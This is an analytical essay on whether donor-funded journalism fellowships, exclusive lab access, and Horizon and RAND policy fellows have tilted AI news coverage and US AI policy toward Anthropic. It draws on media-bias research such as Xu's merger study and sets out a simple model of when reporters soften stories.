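A donor could change a newsroom's coverage without interfering in any story. Suppose a hypothetical newsroom has two staff reporters who each write 50 AI stories a year, including 10 about dangers. A donor pays for a third reporter, who also writes 50, including 25 about dangers. The share of the newsroom's AI stories about dangers rises from 20% to 30% (45 out of 150). The two staff reporters haven't changed their minds, and the new reporter may have written exactly what they wanted to.

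Donor funding matters more when newsrooms are short of money. The Washington Examiner pointed out that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay. An editor making cuts will find it easier to keep covering a subject if someone else is paying for it. But that editor might have wanted an AI reporter anyway, in which case the donor had less effect than paying the salary suggests. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz liked Tarbell's work, but in a review reprinted in the Manifund database, he doubted that people wanting to report on AI still needed fellowships, since there was already so much technology reporting.

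### Whether the fellows favour Anthropic

This is not enough to show that donors have bought gentler treatment for Anthropic. A donor can increase reporting on AI risk without helping any particular company. The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. Its other examples included eating disorders and self-harm encouraged by chatbots, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy used by data centres.

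The Examiner treated these as effective altruist concerns, but several don't fit the movement well. Bigotry and energy use are standard subjects for the AI ethics researchers who often criticise effective altruists for dwelling on extinction. The review also had no comparison group. Reporters without Tarbell's money were also writing about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, and without a count of their stories, nobody can tell how much the fellows' choices differed from theirs.

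More importantly, the review didn't count stories by company. Nobody appears to have published separate counts of how often fellows criticised Anthropic and OpenAI, or compared such counts with those for reporters who have no tie to Tarbell. Tani says fellows have been critical of both companies, but he names no story about Anthropic. His clearest example about OpenAI is the NBC story.

Tarbell's donation page on Every.org, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists 12 stories that it is proud to have supported. One, in The Information, is headlined "Attorneys General Reprimand OpenAI for Child Safety", and another is about the US government's interest in Musk's chatbot Grok. No headline on the list mentions Anthropic, but this is not good evidence of bias in Anthropic's favour, because Tarbell picked the stories to attract donors, most of the headlines name no AI developer, and in 2025 OpenAI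 was more famous than Anthropic and in more trouble with attorneys general. The list covers a broader range of subjects than Tarbell's critics describe, including a defence company's plans for Britain, gambling agents and a scientist who left the US for China.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Tarbell fellows have interviewed, wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that fellows had often read the relevant paper, made fewer factual errors than most journalists he dealt with, and asked critical questions about the limits of the work. He was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation, so he isn't a neutral witness, and his comments concern research rather than Anthropic's conduct. They are still some evidence, since a reporter who went easy on the safety community would not have asked him critical questions.

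Reporting on AI risk could help Anthropic indirectly. Each story about a model that deceives its users makes the company's warnings seem more reasonable, and if the story relies on Anthropic's own research, the company may look unusually candid. But it also gives readers reason to ask why Anthropic is building such models. Someone persuaded that AI might kill everyone could decide to trust the most careful lab or to oppose all of them. To find out which is more common, a researcher would have to measure what readers think of each company after reading the stories, rather than count the stories.

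Tarbell could let researchers test whether its fellowships affect reporters' coverage by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners wrote more about AI risk but treated Anthropic and OpenAI as evenly as the others did, that would suggest the programme had changed what they covered but not how they treated the two companies. With 16 fellows in a year, only some of whom write often about either company, the researchers would need several years of applicants to detect anything but a very large difference.

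### Larger grants and new donors

Tarbell is starting to fund newsrooms as well as individual reporters. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it would give $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027. Its earlier reporting grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, and most of the new ones will be between $50,000 and $500,000. According to Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, the priorities include holding the leading AI companies to account, investigating their lobbying, and covering AI's potential benefits and its effects on jobs. Recipients keep editorial control.

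The first two grants went to projects at the American public broadcaster NPR. A team covering money and power received $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, the podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, received $480,000. Newton is engaged to an Anthropic engineer, and the Tarbell Center's main donors include an early investor in Anthropic. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. The show began only in October 2026, so it is too early to compare how it treats the two companies.

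A grant this size could put more pressure on a newsroom than a fellowship does. A newsroom loses only one junior reporter if a fellow leaves, but the people who make a programme started with $480,000 may need Tarbell to renew the grant. That gives them a reason to avoid annoying Tarbell, although annoying Anthropic might even please the centre, since it asks for accountability reporting on AI companies.

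Future donations may come from Anthropic's own wealth. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projected that new AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed on the stock market (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since listed. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If even a small part of this reached Tarbell, reporters covering Anthropic could be supported by money from people who built the company, an arrangement much more like OpenAI's gifts to newsrooms.

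Readers could probably find out who Tarbell's donors are, because it names everyone who gives it more than $10,000. It is less certain that they would learn this from the story itself. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support, but NBC added its note about the Future of Life Institute only after OpenAI complained.

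## Whether exclusive access buys gentler coverage

An AI lab gives reporters access directly, whereas donors' money reaches them through a third party. The lab can arrange an interview with its chief executive, let a reporter spend several days in its offices, or offer a story to only one outlet. It can also share a research finding under an embargo, which means the reporter agrees not to publish anything before a set time. These favours are valuable because outsiders can see so little of what a lab does. If Anthropic's engineers use Claude to help build its next version, a reporter needs Anthropic's permission to watch.

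A lab can withdraw access without saying so. A press officer might answer a reporter's question an hour after the deadline, or leave the reporter off the list for the next briefing, and the reporter may never find out whether last month's article was the reason. So reporters can worry about losing access even if nobody at the lab has threatened them.

### What a reporter stands to lose

A simple model shows when it would pay a reporter to soften a story. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a reporter can publish a critical story about a lab in full or cut its most damaging paragraphs. The full version brings her a one-time gain of G, in readers, reputation or professional pride, but also a chance p that the lab will cut her off. Access is worth A to her every month, and she gives each month δ times as much weight as the month before, where δ is between 0 and 1. All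 her future access is therefore worth

A(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = δA/(1 − δ).

She would lose this with probability p, so she softens the story if

G < p · δA/(1 − δ).

If p is 0.5, δ is 0.8 and A is 1, her future access is worth 4 and the threshold is 2, so she will cut the paragraphs unless publishing them is worth at least twice as much to her as a month of access. Other reporters would have different thresholds.

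| Reporter | p | δ | A | Threshold for G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the lab regularly | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Has just seen the lab cut off a colleague | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Could get half as much from other sources | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expects to cover something else soon | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The model implies that access should matter most in small stories. A reporter who learns that a lab has covered up a dangerous accident will publish, because the story could make her career. If she notices that a chart in a press release makes the lab's new AI system look better than it is, she has little to gain by pointing it out and may say nothing.

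The model leaves out some things that would lower the threshold. The lab might stop talking to her whatever she writes, so p should be only the extra risk from the harsh version. If she has a 0.2 chance of losing access even after a mild story, the threshold falls from 2 to 1.2. A lab also loses a chance to put its case to readers when it refuses to speak to a national newspaper, so its threats are more believable when it makes them to a freelancer.

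The model also assumes that the reporter is calculating. Steve Waldman, the blogger who left the US Treasury feeling grateful after a briefing with cookies, doesn't seem to have been protecting his next invitation. A reporter who likes the people at a lab might go easy on them even with no future access to lose. Reporters who are about to move to another subject should become harsher if fear of losing access explains their soft coverage, but they probably won't if affection explains it.

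### How executives treat critical journalists

Most of the research on trading access for gentler coverage concerns business journalism. Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, credits part of the theory to the economists Dyck and Zingales, who argued in 2003 that reporters have an unspoken reason to slant stories in a company's favour when they depend on its managers for information. Nobody has to propose a trade, because both sides know the reporter will need information again.

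*Avoiding Bad Press* (Westphal and Deephouse, 2011), a large survey-based study of relations between chief executives and journalists, found that executives whose companies had announced low earnings tended to ingratiate themselves with journalists, who then wrote more positively about the company. Executives also limited or ended contact with journalists who had written negative reports, and this retaliation deterred other journalists from criticising the company later.

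The effect on other journalists makes deference harder to measure. A lab could stop returning one reporter's calls and get milder coverage from ten others. A researcher who compared reporters close to the lab with reporters who had no contact with it might find no difference, because both groups had heard what happened to their colleague.

Shani and Westphal (2016), in *Persona Non Grata?*, found that when a journalist criticises one chief executive, those at other companies tend to distance themselves too, particularly if they are friends of the person criticised, resemble them demographically, or see themselves as fellow members of the corporate elite. This distancing strongly influenced how the journalist later wrote about leaders at all the companies they covered. The size of the effect depended on the journalist's career stage.

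AI executives may be less inclined to unite against a reporter who offends one of them. Dario Amodei called OpenAI's public messaging "mendacious" in a February 2026 memo to Anthropic staff that leaked within days (Fortune, 2026). A reporter who had offended either company might therefore be welcomed by a competitor. But this protects only reporters who are willing to change which lab they cover. A writer known for detailed knowledge of one lab would lose more by being shut out of it, and a writer who relied on a competitor's help might start to favour that competitor.

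Journalists describe a milder version of the problem. For *Meet the press* (2022), Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and interviewed 18. The journalists said they routinely used private phone calls with managers when preparing articles, and that they often faced negative consequences for portraying a company unfavourably. LeCompte's *How Financial Journalists Work* gives figures from an earlier draft of the survey. After a negative article, 53% thought it very likely they would hear from the company's media relations officer, but only 22% thought it very likely they would lose access to its managers.

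The 22% is a share of journalists, not an estimate of p, so it can't be used directly in the model. It does suggest that most of these journalists expected a complaint more than a ban. However, the researchers emailed 4,590 journalists and only about one in ten replied, and LeCompte points out that those who did might be especially scrupulous.

In the survey, 94% of respondents said accuracy was very important to how they were evaluated at work, and 79% said the same of exclusive content. A company can supply an exclusive by granting an interview, which makes its goodwill more valuable to reporters. But a reporter can also get one by revealing something the company wanted to hide, and 83% said that holding companies accountable was a very important personal motive. The pressure to produce exclusives therefore increases the value of both goodwill and damaging revelations, and its overall effect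 on any one reporter is hard to predict.

### The same merger in two newspapers

Nobody can read the article a reporter would have written without the tie. As a partial solution, Xu compared the reporter's article with another newspaper's article about the same event. He took 651 mergers and takeovers between 1997 and 2016 that both the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* covered, and used each paper's first report after the announcement. For each article, he calculated the share of words that appear on a standard list of negative financial terms. Since both papers were writing about the same deal, a difference in tone couldn't come from one deal being better than another.

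Xu counted a reporter as having a working relationship with the buyer if the reporter had written about it at least twice in the previous year. These reporters wrote about 27% of the articles, and they used roughly 37% fewer negative words than reporters without a relationship who covered the same deal. The average article contained about 1.4 negative words per hundred. At that rate, a 500-word story would contain about seven negative words if an unconnected reporter wrote it and between four and five if a connected one did. Xu notes that earlier researchers linked a similar change in tone to spending $200,000 a month on advertising in a national newspaper.

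Articles also had about 20% fewer negative words when the reporter had attended the same university as the buyer's chief executive, and 59% fewer when the two followed each other on Twitter. Hardly any reporters had either tie, though, and Xu warns against drawing strong conclusions from these results.

The gap remained when Xu compared reporters with their own usual tone, so a cheerful temperament alone doesn't explain why the connected reporters were milder. They may have been milder because they knew more. Someone who talks to managers regularly may understand why a merger makes sense when a stranger can't.

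Share prices offer a way to test this. When a connected reporter wrote the *Journal*'s article, the buyer's shares gained about 1.6 percentage points more than otherwise expected over the day of publication and the next. After 40 trading days, these companies' returns had converged to about the same level as other buyers', whereas real insight in the article should have produced a lasting gain. The connected reporters also used fewer numbers and about 10% more tentative words such as "might", which one would not expect from people with better information.

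To test whether the relationship caused the milder tone, Xu looked at companies whose only connected reporter had left for a more senior job at another outlet in the six months before a merger. These companies lost their contact at the paper for reasons that probably had nothing to do with the deal. The results again linked the relationship to milder coverage. Xu says the effect was close in size to the original estimate, but his figures put it at between a little over a third and a little under two thirds of that estimate, depending on what else he allowed for. The test is decent evidence that relationships soften coverage, but it relies on just ten departures and is poor evidence of how much they soften it.

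He then examined 378 articles about companies accused of accounting fraud. Connected reporters used fewer negative words there too, but fraud stories contain far more of them to start with, so his figures imply a reduction of only about 16%. That fits the idea that reporters have more to gain by being blunt about serious wrongdoing. It could also mean that fraud is hard to write about without using negative words.

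The measure of a working relationship is crude because it records only that a reporter wrote about a company repeatedly, not whether they got an interview or feared losing one. Reporters could have been milder because they liked the managers, or because they had heard the company's explanations for so long that they began to believe them. They could also have been thinking about their next job, since connected reporters were 17% more likely to end up working for companies in the industry they had ties to. Any of these could produce deference even if the company's power to withhold access played no part.

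Reporters connected to a buyer also used 39% fewer negative words when writing about companies whose executives sat on the buyer's board. If the same happens in AI, a reporter close to Anthropic might also be gentler with businesses that share a director with it, and a researcher who studied only stories about Anthropic would miss this.

There is less research outside business. For *Reporting on Political Acquaintances*, Van der Goot, van der Meer and Vliegenthart surveyed political journalists and analysed their articles. They noted that the theory was plausible but that there was little evidence linking personal contact with politicians to what reporters wrote. Business reporting can still be useful when it is slanted. Ahern and Peress reviewed the research in *The Role of Media in Financial Decision-Making* and concluded that financial media improve people's decisions on average.

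### Three days inside Anthropic

In March 2026 *Time* put Anthropic on its cover. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth describes spending three days at the company's San Francisco headquarters in February and doing nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers. He wanted to know how Anthropic was using AI to speed up development of more powerful versions of Claude. Then Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon became public, so he and his colleague Billy Perrigo also spoke to defence officials and people familiar with both sides of the negotiations.

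Booth ended his account by thanking his editors, the fact-checkers, an illustrator and Anthropic's Danielle Ghiglieri, whom he thanked for providing "deep access" and for "never shying away from the hard questions". His thanks suggest that he asked hard questions, but they also show the kind of gratitude that Waldman felt at the Treasury. Waldman, however, said that his opinion of the officials had changed, and Booth says nothing similar about Anthropic.

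Breaker, a newsletter about the media business, thought the cover story was too kind. It complained that the article of more than 5,000 words "pumps up" Anthropic's position and "champion[s]" the company while drawing attention to OpenAI's links with the Trump administration and to concerns about ChatGPT's safety. Its examples vary in how well they support this complaint. *Time* wrote that Anthropic's revenues were "a rocket ship", which is admiring. It also wrote that the company's $380 billion valuation was higher than those of Goldman Sachs, McDonald's and Coca-Cola, a fact that a hostile reporter could have used to argue that Anthropic had become too powerful.

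In this dispute, OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon and Anthropic had failed to reach one, so a reporter could criticise OpenAI more without favouring anyone. Harsher treatment of OpenAI would be evidence of deference to Anthropic if the two companies had behaved alike. *Time* also had long-standing ties to OpenAI, which paid to license the magazine's journalism. Its editor-in-chief had interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on stage in December 2023. If these ties had led to gentler coverage of OpenAI, the effect seems to have ended by the time of the cover story.

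The leaked memo offers the most useful comparison because two outlets wrote about it. In it, Amodei told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or praised him, had supported AI regulation, and had kept to its limits on military use. According to Breaker, *Time* reported this as his explanation of events to his employees. Fortune's columnist used the memo against Amodei. The columnist recalled that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem" after the risk to human survival, and was worried that the people running those companies despised each other.

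*Time* had just spent three days with the company and was gentler, as the theory of access predicts. But a long feature and an opinion column serve different purposes, and a columnist with a strong view of the memo would probably have written the same thing after a visit. One pair of articles isn't enough to separate these explanations, and Xu needed hundreds to do so.

Much of what Booth saw would have been hard for anyone to check. He could ask engineers how much of their work Claude was doing, but he couldn't measure it himself, and neither could a competing reporter who had not been let in. Such a visit gives readers information they would otherwise not have, along with the company's own interpretation of it. Even an engineer who answers frankly holds shares whose value depends on the company's success. This makes outside interviews more important, and Booth and Perrigo had plenty of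 them for the Pentagon part of the story.

### Critical stories from outlets with access

*Time* had also published bad news about Anthropic that February, the month of Booth's visit, reporting in an exclusive that the company had abandoned a central promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor, under the old policy Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless the company could be certain the model was safe. The new policy allowed more flexible responses. An executive told *Time* that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

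*Time* reported that Anthropic, a company known for caution, had dropped one of its strictest rules, and Booth still got what he called deep access. This counts against the simplest version of the access theory, in which a magazine keeps quiet to protect a visit. Anthropic either didn't punish the magazine or had more to gain from the cover than from punishing it.

A critical article about a broken safety promise at Anthropic is less useful as evidence against the idea that access buys gentler coverage. The story is so major that a reporter would have published it at almost any plausible level of concern about losing access. Critics of access journalism worry more that reporters leave out minor stories, such as a missing caveat in a list of test results, and famous critical articles can't show whether that happens.

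Anthropic also benefited from the exclusive, because its executive's explanation appeared in the first report and Semafor repeated it to readers who may never have seen the original. Explaining its reasons to a respected magazine first can help a company that has to announce something unpopular. To judge whether *Time* deferred, we would need to know how hard it tested the claim that competitors had left Anthropic no choice, and whether it would have accepted the same excuse from OpenAI.

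Reporters without access could have checked the change themselves in an afternoon by comparing the old and new versions of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February as version 3.0, is public. It includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a changelog going back to the first version in September 2023. Losing access matters much less for a story like this than for one about how Anthropic's engineers use an unreleased model. Outlets that want to limit a lab's influence over them could put more effort into reporting from documents.

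Fortune also had access and published criticism. Besides the column about the memo, it ran a profile of Amodei, based on a meeting with him, that included a section headed "Safety leads to sales". The heading is not quite hostile, but it raises a suspicion many critics have about Anthropic, that caution is good for business.

An outlet's record is limited evidence about the people who work there. The profile's writer may want to interview Amodei again, while a columnist who mostly reacts to the news might not care about getting an interview. Fortune could publish both pieces without either writer giving up anything. An editor worried about access could deliberately give the critical story to someone who has never visited the lab, although that person would probably know less about it.

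### Whom AI stories quote

Content analyses of AI news mostly count sources rather than criticism, including the study of the *New York Times* that Birhane and colleagues cite to show that the newspaper's quotations are lopsided. Barakat, in *Selective Perspectives*, also counted the people mentioned in the newspaper's AI coverage. Of these, 61% worked in the commercial technology industry and 3.5% for civil society organisations. Reporters often presented people from the industry as "experts" and academics or campaigners as "outside experts", and tended to cast the latter as critics or sceptics regardless of what they said.

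These results fit the idea that reporters depend on companies for information, but a reporter can quote a company and still cover it critically. Reporters might also call companies because employees know how the models work, a reason that would apply even if no journalist had ever been invited to an office.

The counts don't suggest that Anthropic gets special attention. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were the people the paper covered most often, and OpenAI and Google were the organisations it mentioned most. Barakat says that stories relied on a simple contrast between hero and villain, and gives Anthropic against OpenAI as one example, which is the closest the analysis comes to comparing labs. She objects that the contrast polarises and oversimplifies the subject, but it would also benefit whichever company was cast as the hero. The published summary includes no figures on how often each company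 was cast in either role, or on whether reporters with better access to Anthropic were more likely to cast it as the hero.

A researcher could adapt Xu's method to test whether exclusive access leads to gentler coverage of AI labs. Two newspapers reporting on the same model launch are in much the same position as two reporting on the same merger, so the researcher could record which reporter had an interview or an early copy of the model and compare their articles.

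Xu's main estimate, from 651 mergers, was a reduction of 0.51 negative words per hundred, with a standard error of 0.067. If AI stories vary as much in tone and a similar share of reporters have access, a study of 100 AI launches would have a standard error of roughly 0.17. It would probably detect an effect as large as Xu's main estimate, but it could easily miss one as small as the 0.19 and 0.32 he estimated from reporters' departures.

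It would be much harder to find out whether access helps Anthropic more than OpenAI. With 50 launches from each company, the effects of access would have to differ by about 0.67 negative words per hundred to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than the effect Xu found for working relationships. Researchers would need many more events, perhaps including smaller ones such as policy changes and research papers. They would also need to know what access each journalist had received. Newspapers could help by saying in each article whether the company had provided an interview, a visit or early information.

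## Whether funded fellows and think tanks changed AI policy

A Senate aide may draft the rules that a reporter can only try to persuade officials to change, so critics have paid close attention to two groups that Open Philanthropy funded before it became Coefficient Giving. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, helped the Biden White House with its 2023 executive order on AI.

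### How outsiders can pay for a Senate aide

Lazzaro (2023) explains in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or the federal government. The office gets a specialist at no cost and decides what the specialist works on. Agencies also use the act to borrow staff from universities, and the university may keep paying the salary while the government reimburses it.

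A fellow has no vote but can still have considerable influence. Suppose a senator wants to act on AI but has no staff who understand it. The fellow decides which experts to call, condenses a long proposal to two pages and suggests questions for a hearing. The senator then chooses among options the fellow selected, and nobody else in the office knows enough to notice what is missing. As late as October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI, according to Irwin (2026) in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting the first.

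Open Philanthropy first ran its own fellowship. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) records $2,869,940 for that year's 15 fellows, who worked on AI or biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks and similar organisations, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Of the two in the Senate, one joined the office of Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the other joined a subcommittee of the Commerce Committee.

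Horizon then took over this kind of placement. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Horizon's seed funding from Open Philanthropy at $2.9 million, which may be the same money. Good Ventures, another of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is about half, before adjusting for inflation, of the $22 million a year that Congress was spending on the Office of Technology Assessment, its own source of technical advice, when legislators closed it in the 1990s.

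### What Politico alleged about Horizon

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows across Washington. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three chief allies in it (Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) each had a fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had recently proposed licences for AI developers. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules. Lazzaro summarised the article's accusation as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

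Many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards the distant dangers of AI and delay useful rules that would restrain companies immediately. David Sacks later raised a different concern, that the network would produce too many rules.

The tie to OpenAI was at least as visible as the tie to Anthropic. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy noted when it interviewed Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, any claim that the fellows were there to help a company needs to specify which one.

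Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing its own people where they might write the laws that govern it. That describes a company's lobbyist better than a Horizon fellow, because Horizon is a nonprofit whose largest known donor is a foundation. But Stretton's underlying concern still applies, because in 2023 Moskovitz still personally owned shares in Anthropic while paying for staff in offices that might regulate it.

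Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that host offices direct the fellows' work, and that it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that society can't rely only on companies to govern technologies this important. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments or against heavy regulation. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

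These replies address fairly well the suspicion that a donor gives the fellows orders. They do less to address self-selection. People who fear AI are probably more likely to apply, as with the Tarbell fellowships for journalists. A promise that the host office directs the work also means less when the office took on a fellow because nobody there understood the subject.

### What happened to the bills

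The record on Horizon has plenty of detail on where fellows worked but little on what they wrote. Blumenthal's licensing plan is the clearest example. He and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published it in September 2023, but Congress never passed it. The plan could have protected large developers from newcomers. Its supporters thought that licences for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources. Critics thought that any limit on who could build risky AI would keep the existing leaders ahead. Sam Altman had publicly suggested licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee that May, so Blumenthal did not need a fellow to bring him the idea.

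The Trump administration later considered licensing too. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a "brief flirtation" with the idea before the president signed a much milder order on 2 June 2026. That White House was unlikely to be taking instructions from effective altruists, so its interest suggests that officials can arrive at the idea without a funded fellow. Blumenthal's proposal is therefore weak evidence that his fellow steered him.

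Fellows' work on export controls is better documented. These controls limit sales of advanced computer chips to China, and many effective altruists support them. According to Horizon's own profile, one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls". Another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Both later received offers to continue in government. Neither profile links the fellow to a particular rule, and many members of the Foreign Affairs Committee wanted tight controls on China for their own reasons.

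Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have made chip makers offer their best products to American customers before foreign ones. Senators put it into their version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to write the bill. It would have helped every American company that buys such chips, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and hurt Nvidia, which sells them.

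Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) concludes that Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026, so it is hard to argue that fellows won Anthropic a favourable law. They may still have changed what senators worried about, or helped to kill a proposal that nobody outside a senator's office saw.

Researchers could learn more by following the same office over time. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably interested in AI already, so comparing them with other offices would mostly measure that interest. A better comparison would be with offices that wanted a fellow and didn't get one. These shouldn't be hard to find, because demand for technical staff is high. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation that recommends the programme, reports that Horizon had placed all its fellows so far.

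### Horizon since the dispute

Horizon kept growing despite the publicity. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement for applicants, offers placements of up to two years and membership of a network of more than 85 fellows and alumni. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has also started a part-time online programme for people moving into AI policy (*Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026). Founders Pledge found that everyone who had finished the fellowship by the time of its evaluation had stayed in policy or public service. A donor who pays for one or two years of a fellow's work may therefore affect a much longer career, although some fellows would have gone into government anyway.

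Other groups now do similar work. Transformer, a newsletter that shares its main funder with Horizon, describes a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for staff already in Congress and the administration in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. The think tank that runs the fellowship also helps organise trips to San Francisco, where policymakers hear from AI companies. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that he thinks outside fellowships are broadly good but wonders why Congress doesn't hire these people itself. One of his allies estimated that a new Office of Technology Assessment would cost about $100 million a year. That is a trivial part of the federal budget, but few politicians want to ask voters for more congressional staff.

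### RAND's grants and its part in the 2023 order

RAND had a more direct route into policy than any single fellow. Jason Matheny, its chief executive, worked in the Biden White House until June 2022. He also founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where two of Horizon's senior staff once worked, and he sat on Horizon's board for a time. In 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

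Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $27 million for this work between 2023 and 2025 and let Matheny decide how to spend it.

| When | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | about $5.5 million | Fellowships and research on emerging technology |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's technology and security policy centre |
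| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, a graduate school, China studies and a research fund |

The first figure is the $16 million that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, attributed to all of 2023, minus the October gift. The second comes from Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), the next two from later Open Philanthropy notices, one of them from 2024, and the last from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

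Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave that total in a committee letter to Matheny (2024). Much of what he wrote about the executive order relied on a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in Section 4, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND made initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's work had contributed to export rules and to a major executive action due the following week.

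RAND was therefore clearly involved, but the extent of its involvement is uncertain. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the head of RAND's technology and security centre, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. He cited the testimony and the order but didn't match the recommendations to passages in the order. Even if all six match, the White House may have adopted RAND's ideas, or Alstott may have recommended things he knew officials were already writing, since Biden signed the order only six weeks after the hearing. RAND's dated drafts would show which words appeared there first. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role but quoted none of the drafts.

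His letter is unreliable in other respects. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although it is a foundation with its own donors, and he treated Section 4 mainly as a plan to control speech. He also wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's trust, but according to Anthropic, Matheny had left in December 2023 to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work. The relevant conflict remains, because Matheny was still a trustee while RAND was advising the White House. RAND was also linked to OpenAI through Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

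### Whom Section 4 helped

Section 4 mainly required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. That threshold was several times what outsiders thought any existing model had used. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data. The order did not require anyone to get a licence or wait for permission.

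The reporting requirement was therefore poorly suited to shutting out start-ups. A company with a few million dollars could not have afforded to train a model of that size, so it had nothing to report. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic would all have had to file, and the work was new for all of them. Anthropic may have found it slightly easier because it already wrote up such tests for its safety policy. But its main competitors had also promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks, so the advantage can't have been large.

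Other parts of Section 4 have no obvious connection with Anthropic's profits. One required officials to set standards for companies that make synthetic DNA, so that nobody could order the ingredients of a dangerous virus. This looks much more like the influence of a funder with a long-standing interest in AI and pandemics than a favour to an AI lab. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports a related criticism, that RAND's sympathies might lead it to neglect present harms such as racial bias and copyright infringement. That criticism may be fair, but it concerns which dangers got attention and does not depend on Anthropic.

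Legislators soon worried about RAND's influence on how the order was carried out. Under the order, the standards agency NIST had to work out how to test AI models. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST about a grant it was planning for AI safety research, and DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) connects their letter with RAND. The committee had good reason to ask how NIST was choosing whom to fund. A group that helps write an order and then receives public money to carry it out can apply the same assumptions at both stages, without outsiders necessarily having a say.

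None of this influence lasted long. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later he signed another directing officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced models, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. A new president could undo whatever RAND had won for its funders or for Anthropic. The government's testing centre survived under other names.

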